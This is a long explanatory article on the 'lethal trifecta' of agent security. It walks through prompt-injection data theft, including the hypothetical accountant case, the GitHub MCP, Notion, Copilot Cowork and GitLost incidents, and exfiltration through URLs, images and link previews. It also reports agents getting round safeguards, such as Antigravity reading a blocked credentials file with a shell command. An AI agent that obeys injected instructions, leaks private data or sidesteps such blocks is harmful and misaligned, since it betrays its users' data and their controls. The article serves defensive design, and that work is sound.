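# Removing one capability of the lethal trifecta: read-only servers and agents with no outbound channel

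## Why an agent should not combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send

The lethal trifecta is a combination of three capabilities that lets an outsider steal data through an AI agent: the agent can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about the security of language models, introduced the term in his June 2025 post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three capabilities into handing over data, and that people who assemble their own agents can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. An agent that lacks one of the three cannot complete the theft, however its model responds to the attacker's text.

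### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes part of an agent when an ordinary program around it, called the harness, lets that text cause actions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file or fetches a web page. The harness carries out these calls and can refuse them.

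The essay *What is an agent?* traces one call to a tool that returns today's date. The harness sends the model the user's question and a short description of the tool. The model cannot determine the date by itself, so it outputs a structured request to run the tool. The harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then answers the question. An agent repeats this cycle many times, and the model chooses each step based on the last result.

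The model therefore never opens a file or a network connection itself. It writes a request that ordinary code in the harness either carries out or refuses, so the harness is a natural place to enforce rules about what the agent can do. Hostile text lingers because the model keeps nothing from one step to the next, and the harness resends the earlier conversation each time. A paragraph that came in at step two is still in the model's input at step twenty unless someone has written code to remove it.

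Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the application that runs the model (the host) can connect to many servers at once. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists easy combination of servers as a design principle. The design also prevents each server from reading the whole conversation or accessing other servers, and the host enforces these limits. This isolation is sensible for privacy, but it means that the developer of a mail server cannot know whether the same agent also has access to a payroll database. Because the trifecta depends on the agent's combined tools, whoever assembles the agent has to check for it.

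In a prompt injection attack on such an agent, someone hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a person talks a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor, because developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that the problem belongs to the vendor. When a prompt injection attack gets private data out to someone who should not have it, the leak is called exfiltration.

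### One theft, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an accountant handles her email with an assistant that has tools to read her inbox, search her client files and send messages.

1. A stranger emails the accountant. The message looks like a routine query about an invoice, but one paragraph is meant for the assistant. It asks for a certain client's bank details, to go to an address the stranger controls.
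2. Next morning the accountant asks the assistant to go through the new mail and answer anything routine.
3. The model requests the inbox and the harness returns it. The stranger's paragraph now sits in the same stream of text as the accountant's request.
4. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and requests a search of the client files. The harness runs the search, since searching client files is one of the things the assistant is for.
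5. The model requests a message to the stranger's address with the bank details in the body, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes the accountant a summary of her mail, which may or may not mention any of this.

The stranger broke into nothing. Every call was of a kind the accountant had allowed.

Removing any one of the three capabilities would stop this attack. If the assistant cannot send, step 5 fails and the bank details stay with the accountant. If the harness passes the model only text that she and her staff wrote, the stranger's paragraph never reaches it. If the assistant has no private data, it can follow the stranger's instructions completely and still have no private data to send. Removing private data takes more than deleting the client-file tool, because the email tool supplies private correspondence as well as untrusted content.

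The argument is a conjunction. Write $P$ for access to private data, $U$ for exposure to untrusted content, $S$ for a way to send, and $O$ for the event that the model obeys the hidden instructions. Then

$$\text{theft} \Rightarrow P \wedge U \wedge S \wedge O,$$

and making any one of the four false is enough to stop the theft. $P$, $U$ and $S$ are facts about how someone built the agent. $O$ is a fact about how a model behaves on a particular input, and nobody building the agent controls it fully.

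The formula holds only if $S$ covers much more than email. Willison's list of ways out includes any web request, the loading of an image, and a link that the user might click, because the requested address can itself contain the stolen data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) assumes an adversary who can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. It gives the example of a public web search, which may show up in a website's visitor statistics. So $S$ is true whenever the agent has an outbound channel, meaning any effect of its behaviour that an attacker can observe, even if nobody built it for sending.

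The formula also covers only data theft through injected text. According to the same paper, a model can misread its user and make a harmful call even when everything it has read is trustworthy. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete files or give the accountant a false summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) quotes security researcher Ariel Fogel as saying that some attacks work with only two of the properties. Fogel considers the trifecta and Meta's related Rule of Two useful heuristics but not a complete defence. That is plainly right for harms other than theft. A data theft that seemed to involve only two of the properties would be a reason to look for a channel the builder missed.

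### Why nobody can rely on the model to refuse

Making $O$ false would be much more convenient, since the agent could keep all three capabilities, but the way language models process text makes this difficult. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can fix SQL injection at its root by sending a user's input in a form that the engine will never interpret as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older term for a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority induced it to.

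Harnesses tag text by source, such as user or tool output, and developers train models to respect the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those tags. They trained simple classifiers on the activations from identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put text that reads like a user's inside the tag for tool output. Across four open-weight models, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text. These scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up a file, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the injected command scored lowest as user text and 70 percent when it scored highest.

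Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections do so largely by recognising attacks that appeared in their training. In one of their experiments, a standard injection succeeded against most models no more than 2 percent of the time. When the researchers added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own and argued for following the same command, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. They probed the internals only of models with up to about 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the mechanism applies to the largest models.

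Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison answers that 95 percent is a failing grade in web security. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, had already said the same of 99 percent, because attackers keep probing a system until they find a weakness. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1 - 0.95^n$. That chance is 64 percent after 20 attempts and passes 99 percent after 90. With a 99 percent filter, it takes 459 attempts to pass 99 percent, which is still a small number of emails for an attacker to send.

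Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. A filter that catches one wording probably catches similar ones, but an attacker who learns from each failure improves on the next try. David C argues that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may expose them early. But an attacker can often practice on a private copy of the same product, where the victim has no logs. The 95 percent is also an average over a collection of attacks, and an attacker can use one outside it. Better scores don't remove that problem. When none of 720 attempts succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, Willison still asked for independent confirmation in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

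### What "by architecture" means

A protection holds by architecture if it holds even when the attacker chooses every word the model writes. Let $M$ be the set of all texts the model could produce over a run, and let $\text{leak}(m)$ mean that the harness, acting on text $m$, lets private data reach the attacker. The requirement is

$$\forall m \in M:\ \neg\,\text{leak}(m).$$

A well-trained model offers a weaker assurance, that leaks are rare among the texts it tends to write under the attacks someone has tried.

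A builder can use the definition to check a design on paper by imagining that the model is replaced with a program the attacker wrote, while the harness and tools stay unchanged. If private data could then get out, the design does not protect it, however well the real model behaves in trials. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) includes an attacker almost as strong in a formal threat model. This attacker chooses which passages the model will treat as instructions and decides in advance when the model will obey them.

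In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) replaced the live model with a fixed output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, executed the request against a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker that compares each call's arguments with lists written by a human operator, blocked the same request. The checker doesn't use a model to make its decision, and its lists must come from a source the model cannot influence, because otherwise an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the lists. The checker blocks the call whether it was caused by a hostile email or by a backdoor planted in the model's weights.

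ScopeGate is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary code enforces the rule and gives the same answer whatever anyone has persuaded the model to believe. Such code can still have bugs. An early prototype approved payments whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the spending limit missed it. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with a suite of 48 attempted bypasses and fixed it, after which none of the 48 got through. The advantage over a trained refusal is that the fix works for that input however the attacker words the email that leads to it.

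He also found that LangChain and two other toolkits let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none of them checks the argument values of each call against a policy. This matters when a builder narrows one of the trifecta's capabilities instead of removing it. Leaving the send tool out of the accountant's assistant takes a single decision at setup, provided no other tool can send data out. If the assistant may write only to existing clients, the recipient of every message has to be checked, and the assistant could still send one client's data to another.

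Telling the model in its instructions to ignore commands in emails affects only $O$. Willison calls this "prompt begging". Training also affects $O$, and far more effectively. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser after discovering a new class of injection through its own automated attacks. In its post, the company still said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

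Training is still useful because many things a user wants from an agent, such as an honest summary, cannot be expressed as rules in the harness's code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends deterministic controls wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model, and probabilistic defences to reduce the remaining risk. "This process opens no network connections" is one such property. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that careful design may keep a system secure even when its model is vulnerable. Their approach deliberately prevents agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer any reliable guarantees.

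### Where the term comes from

Willison's post of 16 June 2025 named the lethal trifecta, a problem researchers had been reporting for two years. It lists 17 affected products and services, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. The three newest cases, all from the preceding weeks, were Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official MCP server. The GitHub server had all three capabilities by itself: it could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish their contents by proposing a change to a public project.

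These were mostly demonstrations by researchers, and the damage on record was small. *Why AI systems may never be secure*, an Economist article reprinted in Mint, reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the Copilot flaw before the fix. In the same article, Willison remarks that no one had yet lost millions this way. He writes that almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the route out so that injected instructions could no longer send out the data they had collected. In the terms used above, they made $S$ false and left $O$ alone. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for a customer who connects a mail server, a document store and a web browser to one agent. Willison's warning was meant for those customers.

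Other writers use the same phrase for different sets of three properties. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* credits Willison and gives his three, then lists alternatives from security specialists, including an agent's power to change other company systems, its ability to modify its own code, and its unpredictable running costs. Those are real concerns, but removing one of them would not stop the accountant's assistant from mailing out bank details. A buyer who hears that a product avoids the lethal trifecta should ask which three properties the vendor means.

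## Listing what the agent reads, who can write to it, and where its output can be seen

Before removing one capability of the trifecta, a builder has to find out which of the agent's tools provide it. The builder can make an inventory with one row per tool, recording whether the tool reads private data, whether outsiders can write any of what it returns, and who can observe the effects of a call. The *Issue Code Reference*, the manual for an MCP server scanner from the security company Invariant Labs, has a label for each capability (private data tool, untrusted content tool and public sink tool), and a single tool can have all three.

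### Answering the three questions

Whether a tool reads private data depends more on its credentials than on its name. A code-hosting tool can't read private data if its key covers only public projects, but with its owner's full key it can read whatever she can. Builders also overlook private data in less obvious places, such as passwords in configuration files, the agent's memory of earlier conversations, and pages on the company's internal network. A web fetcher can expose private data if someone asks it for an internal address. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers in July 2026. One of the flaws he reported let an outsider use a server to contact its cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that can return credentials.

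The answer to the second question depends on who wrote the text, even if someone else supplied it. A user who uploads a customer's PDF passes on the customer's words. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, and a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes a demonstration that needed only a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A company's own database can return untrusted content if customers typed any of its text. In the Supabase case, the attacker's instructions arrived in a support ticket.

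The answer to the third question should be a list of people and machines, because a yes or no leaves out too much. Under the MCP standard, server authors can attach hints to their tools. One of them, readOnlyHint, marks a tool that doesn't modify its environment. A web fetcher modifies nothing, so its author can truthfully set this hint, yet every fetch shows a website's owner what the agent requested. Another, openWorldHint, marks tools that deal with outside parties, so it is a useful reminder to ask the second and third questions. In March 2026 no hint marked private data, though several open proposals would have added one. A malicious server can set readOnlyHint and delete files anyway, so the standard requires client programs to distrust hints from any server they have no other reason to trust.

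### Adding up the rows

Suppose a small software company gives its support staff an agent with three servers: a read-only server for the customer database, an issue tracker where customers report bugs, and a web fetcher. The tracker gets two rows in the list, because the agent reads text from customers when it opens issues and writes its own text when it comments on them. The window that shows the agent's replies also gets a row, even though it isn't a tool, because it displays text that the model wrote.

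| Row | Reads private data? | Can outsiders write what it returns? | Who can observe its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query (read-only) | Yes, customer accounts | Yes, wherever customers typed the text | Database administrators |
| Tracker: read issues | Some, in internal issues | Yes, anyone can file an issue | The tracker's operator |
| Tracker: add a comment | No | No, it returns a confirmation | Anyone who can open the issue, and its email subscribers |
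| Web fetcher | No, unless it can reach internal addresses | Yes | The owner of every site it contacts |
| Reply window | No | No | The user, and any server from which the window loads images or previews |
| **Whole session** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Strangers** |

The last row is the union of the rows above it. A session here means one run of the agent with everything connected to it, and if any row supplies a capability, the session has it. Let $T$ be the set of rows, and let $p(t)$, $u(t)$ and $s(t)$ be true when row $t$ reads private data, returns untrusted content, or has effects that an attacker can observe. Then

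$$P=\bigvee_{t\in T}p(t),\qquad U=\bigvee_{t\in T}u(t),\qquad S=\bigvee_{t\in T}s(t),$$

and the session has the trifecta when all three are true. The authors of the Model Context Protocol post make the same point when they call the risk a property of the session and not of any single server. The rule is pessimistic on purpose. It ignores which tool the agent would plausibly use after which, because text from any tool stays in the conversation and can influence a call to any other.

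In the example, the database and the web fetcher are enough to allow data theft. The database server sends nothing out and the fetcher has no private data, but when both are in one session, a hostile web page can direct the agent to look up an account and then request a page whose address contains the details. Making the database read-only protected the records from changes but not from theft. Removing the fetcher doesn't prevent theft either, because the tracker takes in strangers' text and publishes comments. If the company also removes the comment tool, the reply window is the only listed way left for data to reach a stranger.

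Snyk, another security company, described a real agent with much the same rows. In the code editor Cursor, the agent could read tickets in the Jira issue tracker, which anyone could submit, and local files, which might contain credentials. It could also send data out in the address of a web request.

GitHub's official MCP server fills every column by itself. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected it to a demonstration account with a public project and several private ones. They filed a malicious issue on the public project and, playing the account's owner, asked Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop app to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, collected material from the private projects and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could view. The leak included the names of private projects and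 the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The desktop app asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. They proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, limiting an agent to one repository (one project's store of code) per session. The rule limits which capabilities in the inventory can combine in one session. A session on the public project reads strangers' issues but no private code. A session on a private project reads private code, but strangers can neither file issues there nor read its pull requests. The protection also depends on the other tools in the inventory, since a web fetcher in the private session would supply both missing capabilities.

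### Outbound channels that are easy to miss

Many of the channels that builders overlook are requests for information. To load a page, a program sends the site a GET request containing the page's full address, which can include almost any text after the site's name. If an agent requests an address on an attacker's site that contains a client's bank details, the attacker receives those details even if the page doesn't exist, because the site still logs the request. Looking up a site's name can also leak data, since the name can contain the data and the attacker can run the server that answers the lookup. Even an agent allowed only to follow links it finds on a page reveals something by which link it chooses, and attackers have used such choices to spell out a name letter by letter.

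Some search tools can send data to servers other than the search company's, which most people would leave out when filling in the row. In September 2025, Notion, an app for notes and documents, released agents whose search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. The security firm CodeIntegrity built an attack on this within about a day. The Decoder reported that the firm's test document was a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. Willison explains in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that the PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to read a list of clients and their revenue, put the data into a web address and "search" for it. The search tool then sent the data to the attacker's server as part of the request.

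An inventory based on tool names would have listed Notion's tool as a search box, so the builder has to check what inputs each tool accepts and what the code does with them. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting web addresses. That would have closed this channel, but not any opened by Notion's connections to GitHub, Gmail and other services. Notion now lets administrators turn off web search or restrict which addresses agents may visit, and it requires users to approve suspicious links.

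The program that displays the agent's output can also send requests after the agent has finished. If a chat window shows images, the model can write an image tag whose address contains private data, and the window requests that address as soon as the message appears. The user sees a small picture or a broken icon. Images were the channel in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce.

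Link previews work in the same way. Slack, Discord and Telegram fetch the pages behind links in a message to show a title and a thumbnail. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how that fetch can leak data from a chatbot, and passes on security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack should turn off previews for their own messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later showed that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant used through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram setup. With previews on, the data leaks when the message arrives, even if the user never clicks the link. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns Telegram previews off.

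Microsoft Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages. Microsoft's documentation stated that the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. This left a gap because Teams and Outlook load external images, so opening such a message can contact an attacker's server.

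The attack began with a skill, a file of instructions that a user adds to teach the agent a task. People often download skills written by strangers, and in this one five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of her week, the agent obtained download links for her recent files, placed them in image addresses and sent her the result in Teams. Opening the message sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files without logging in. The attack worked in all five trials. A narrow channel offers little protection against such attacks, because a short password or download link can give access to far more data than the channel itself could carry.

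An agent can also leak data without contacting an attacker's server, by writing it somewhere the attacker can read. Comments on public issues and changes to public code are obvious examples. Shared documents, calendar entries and customer records are less obvious, but contractors, clients or former staff may be able to open them. Logs also belong on the list of places where others can see the agent's output. Anyone can read the build logs of many public software projects, so an agent that prints a password while running a test there publishes it. Error reports often go to an outside monitoring company.

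The inventory can also become outdated as agents write to shared records. *MCPHunt* (2026) examines agents connected to eight MCP servers with no attacker present, using planted marker strings in place of real secrets. It defines the failure as an agent reading a sensitive value and later writing it across a trust boundary, for example by including a credential in a document when it could have redacted it. Neither step is harmful alone, but afterwards any tool that reads the document reads private data, even if the inventory originally listed that tool as reading none.

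Users are an outbound channel. An agent under an attacker's influence can give its user a link to click, or ask her to paste "diagnostic" text into a form. The request then leaves from her browser, so network limits on the agent don't stop it. The agent may also run code that someone else wrote. Willison gives the example of project instructions that say a particular package must be installed before the tests will run, when the package uploads every file it can reach. For a tool that runs commands, the list of observers has to include anyone whose code those commands might download.

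### How often servers supply each capability

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted the three capabilities across 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its labels. The researchers then ran the 5,666 candidates in Cursor to test whether each worked as described. They confirmed at least one of the capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7 percent) on 370 servers (27.2 percent).

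| Capability | Confirmed tools, of 12,230 | Kind of server with the highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | Social media (10 of 36 servers) |
| Reads private data | 406 | Development and testing (32 of 110) |
| Sends data out | 190 | Communication and email (20 of 54) |

Only two tools and two servers had all three capabilities. These counts are best read as minimums. About 30 percent of the servers needed accounts on outside services, many of which the researchers could not easily open. The researchers also counted a tool as a sender only if it could send or publish arbitrary text. Only six of the 487 tools that take in outside text also counted as senders, but any of the 487 that fetches a URL the model chooses can send data in that URL.

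Zhao and colleagues then tested ten chains of tools, each with one tool per capability. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth took all three from a single Microsoft 365 server. They tried each chain ten times, with Cursor set to run without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that the model found it unnatural to use such unrelated tools together. If so, the model's behaviour prevented the leak, and the folder tool could still publish any text the model gave it.

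In a separate test with one chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while most succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a result is not a good reason to leave a row out of the inventory, because the Copilot Cowork attack succeeded at least half a year later against Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from the same company as Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The trifecta is far more common in finished products than in single servers. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, assessed 100 production agents and found it nearly universal. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) gives the figure as 98 percent. The assessors chose well-known products in ten classes rather than a random sample, so the figure describes leading products, not all agents in use. Even so, the union rule predicts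 roughly this difference between two servers in 1,360 and 98 products in 100, since a product's value usually comes from connecting many sources.

Pynt, a security company, studied 281 MCP configurations to estimate how quickly the risk grows with each added server. It found that 13 percent accepted input an attacker could control and 72 percent allowed privileged actions, such as writing to disk or running code. It put the chance of an exploitable combination at 36 percent with two servers, 52 percent with three and 92 percent with ten. If servers were drawn independently at the two published rates, the chances would be about 22, 33 and 75 percent, so Pynt's figures are better evidence that the risk grows than of how much it grows. They also concern privileged actions, which overlap only partly with ways to send data out.

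Tools that run shell commands deserve their own row in the inventory, because one such tool can read files, fetch web pages and upload data. Padilla found 687 of them without access controls across 640 confirmed servers on the public internet. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated usage from downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 percent, driven by general-purpose tools such as those that run shell commands. That share includes edits to local files, so it overstates the growth in sending data out, but an inventory made in 2024 would still poorly describe a typical agent today.

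### Keeping the inventory accurate

Software can draft the table. Snyk offers an analysis that maps every sequence in which an agent might use its tools, with the trust level and sensitivity of each, and flags the sequences that could leak data. In its first pass, Zhao and colleagues' language model found 98.0 percent of the tools that reviewers considered risky, and 85.5 percent of its labels were correct. That is accurate enough for a first draft, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in less than a minute, while a missed tool may lead to a leak. But the model used the narrow definition of sending. A scanner that did the same would miss the data a web fetcher can send out in the addresses it requests, so someone still has to check the observers by hand.

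The table should describe the agent as the company will run it. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring every product twice, as shipped by the vendor and as configured by the customer, because the two scores often differ more than the average scores of whole classes of agent do. Servers also change. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan, and 41.6 percent of them had disappeared 72 hours later. A server that stays up can alter its tools at any time. Invariant Labs' scanner warns when a tool's description changes, but a server's author can change the code behind a tool without changing the description. The company can prevent this on servers it runs itself by pinning the version. For other servers, the harness can at least refuse any tool that isn't in the table or whose description has changed since the review.

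## Choosing which capability to remove

Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the theft, but the choice affects what the user loses and how much harm a mistake can do. If the builder overlooks one source of strangers' text, an attacker may be able to direct everything the agent does. If the builder overlooks one outbound channel, everything the agent can read may leave through it. If the builder overlooks a secret, usually only that secret is exposed, unless it is a password or key that gives access to more. A mistake therefore does the least harm when the builder chooses to remove private data, but that choice also rules out the most tasks.

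### Working without private data

A builder can remove private data by giving the agent only what could safely become public, such as a test account, invented customer records or a browser that isn't logged in to anything. Coding agents often need some real credentials. Willison advises that any credentials the agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

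He gave that advice after PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor. By default, Antigravity refused to open files that a project excludes from its shared code, which often include the file of cloud keys, but the model read that file with a shell command. Taking the real keys off the machine puts them out of reach of every tool, not just the one that is blocked.

An agent working on one project rarely needs to read other projects. Noma Security's GitLost attack exploited such unneeded access in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a vulnerable workflow that read issues in a public repository, posted public comments, and could read the organisation's private repositories. The attacker only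 had to open an issue and wait. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them. A credential for the public repository alone would have left the agent nothing private to publish. GitHub's servers check the credential on every request, so that limit doesn't depend on the model.

A credential for one *private* project limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't prevent theft. Altered records can also leave private data exposed, because a copy of the customer database with the names deleted may still identify people. Fully invented records avoid this, and the user loses almost nothing by using them for a job such as testing a sign-up form, but they can't help someone who wants a summary of her inbox.

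### Accepting text only from trusted authors

Cursor's developers recommended removing untrusted content instead. In 2025 Zenity Labs, a security company, showed them a theft through Jira in which a stranger's support email automatically became a ticket that the agent read. They replied that this was a known issue and users should review each MCP server before installing it and use only those that access trusted content. Willison objected that this is "pretty difficult", because attackers have so many ways to get text to the model. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in automated build systems, lists several: descriptions of proposed changes, issues from anonymous users, comments in third-party code the project depends on, and web pages fetched for research.

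Cursor's advice also relies on users knowing where text comes from. A developer who connects the company's own Jira server could reasonably think he is following the advice if he doesn't know that customers' emails become tickets.

GitHub's lockdown mode leaves less to the user's judgement. It is an option in GitHub's official MCP server and is unrelated to ChatGPT's lockdown mode, which restricts what goes out. The server checks who wrote an item in a public repository and passes it on only if the author has push access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly. According to GitHub's announcement, the server returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request by someone without that access, and removes comments and reviews by such users from the results it returns.

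The manual for version 1.4.0 of the server, which GitHub released in June 2026, lists seven read operations that lockdown mode covers. It doesn't list the operations that return a pull request's code changes, search code, or fetch a file from a change that nobody has accepted yet. A builder should assume that strangers' text can arrive through these until a test shows otherwise. They are awkward to switch off because a builder can only select whole tools, and a single tool, pull_request_read, handles both a pull request's code changes and its description, which lockdown mode covers.

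The filter also checks only which account posted a text, so a customer's bug report gets through if a maintainer pastes it into an issue. Lockdown mode doesn't filter private repositories, although their issues may contain text from outside emails. It also exempts certain bots, and in April 2026 the developer kerobbi (2026) proposed adding GitHub's automation account to that list, which could let through a stranger's text whenever an automated job reposts it.

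The same proposal replaced a permission check that required more access than many automated credentials have. Without that access, the check returned an empty list and no error, so the server treated every author as untrusted and blocked everything. This failure is safe, but users who see an empty issue tracker may well turn the protection off. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a similar result from August. The tester, who wasn't a collaborator on the repository, couldn't read an issue even though its author should have had push access. GitHub had refused the server's attempt to look up the author's permissions with the tester's credential. In practice, the mode suits people protecting their own projects.

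Another flaw affected servers with several users. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026), versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 ran everyone's permission checks with the credentials of the first user to connect.

The main drawback of removing untrusted content is that the agent can no longer do jobs that consist of reading what strangers write. GitHub says a project can turn lockdown mode off for uses such as issue triage, spam detection and planning if the workflow has other suitable safeguards.

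GitHub's Agentic Workflows have a more adjustable filter with four levels of trust. The strictest admits only material merged into the project's main code. The next, "approved", adds text from the project's owners, members and collaborators. GitHub applies this level by default to public repositories and applies no filter by default to private ones. It suggests the third level for community triage, but that level also admits first-time contributors, so it offers little protection against a determined attacker. The fourth admits everyone except blocked users. A maintainer can also label a single outside issue as approved, so a person reads the text before the model does.

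GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's level of trust. The filter also can't stop an agent from leaking one repository's data into another.

### Closing the ways out

Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest capability to remove. In June 2026 he added that restricting it reduces a system's usefulness least. People mostly want an agent to find, read and summarise things, and it can still do that with private files and text from strangers when it can't send anything.

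Willison's advice about Atlassian, which makes Jira, shows how little an agent can lose when one capability is restricted. The security company Cato Networks had demonstrated that a malicious support ticket could make an employee's agent copy internal data into a reply that the attacker could read. Willison recommended that Atlassian's server post such replies only after a person confirms them. The agent could still read the ticket, search internal records and draft an answer. Some servers have a setting, such as GitHub's read-only mode, that imposes a similar restriction.

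Outbound connections are also easier to restrict than incoming text. The builder controls the machine and the harness, so a single network rule can block even connections that nobody thought to list. No comparable rule exists for incoming text, because trustworthy and hostile files can arrive over the same connection. A builder can also test an outbound channel by trying to send a harmless marker through it, but has no similar test for whether a document's author is honest.

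Removing the outbound channel is easy to get wrong, since one overlooked image address can be enough to leak data. It is also not an option for an agent whose purpose is to act in the outside world, such as one that negotiates with suppliers by email.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers theft and also some attacks that do damage without stealing anything. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

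- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering anything, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose a support agent reads customers' tickets and can edit the account database, but can't send anything out. It doesn't have the full trifecta, yet a hostile ticket could make it delete accounts. Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties and isn't allowed to run unsupervised.

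Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could work in a test environment with no sensitive data. Or it could read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The name comes from *The Rule Of 2*, a 2019 guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Under this rule, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. An unsafe language permits memory errors, which attackers can use to take over a program. Such errors were the obvious cause of all but about five of the 130 critical bugs that Chromium had made public by March 2019.

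Chromium's programmers can rewrite vulnerable code in a safer language, as they did with one of the browser's data parsers, and then let it handle hostile input at high privilege. The equivalent for an agent would be a model that reliably refuses injected instructions, which agent builders don't have. Chromium's standard for trusting a source is also much stricter, and requires cryptographic proof that the data comes from a business Chromium trusts. An email from a close friend doesn't meet that standard, since someone may have taken over the friend's account.

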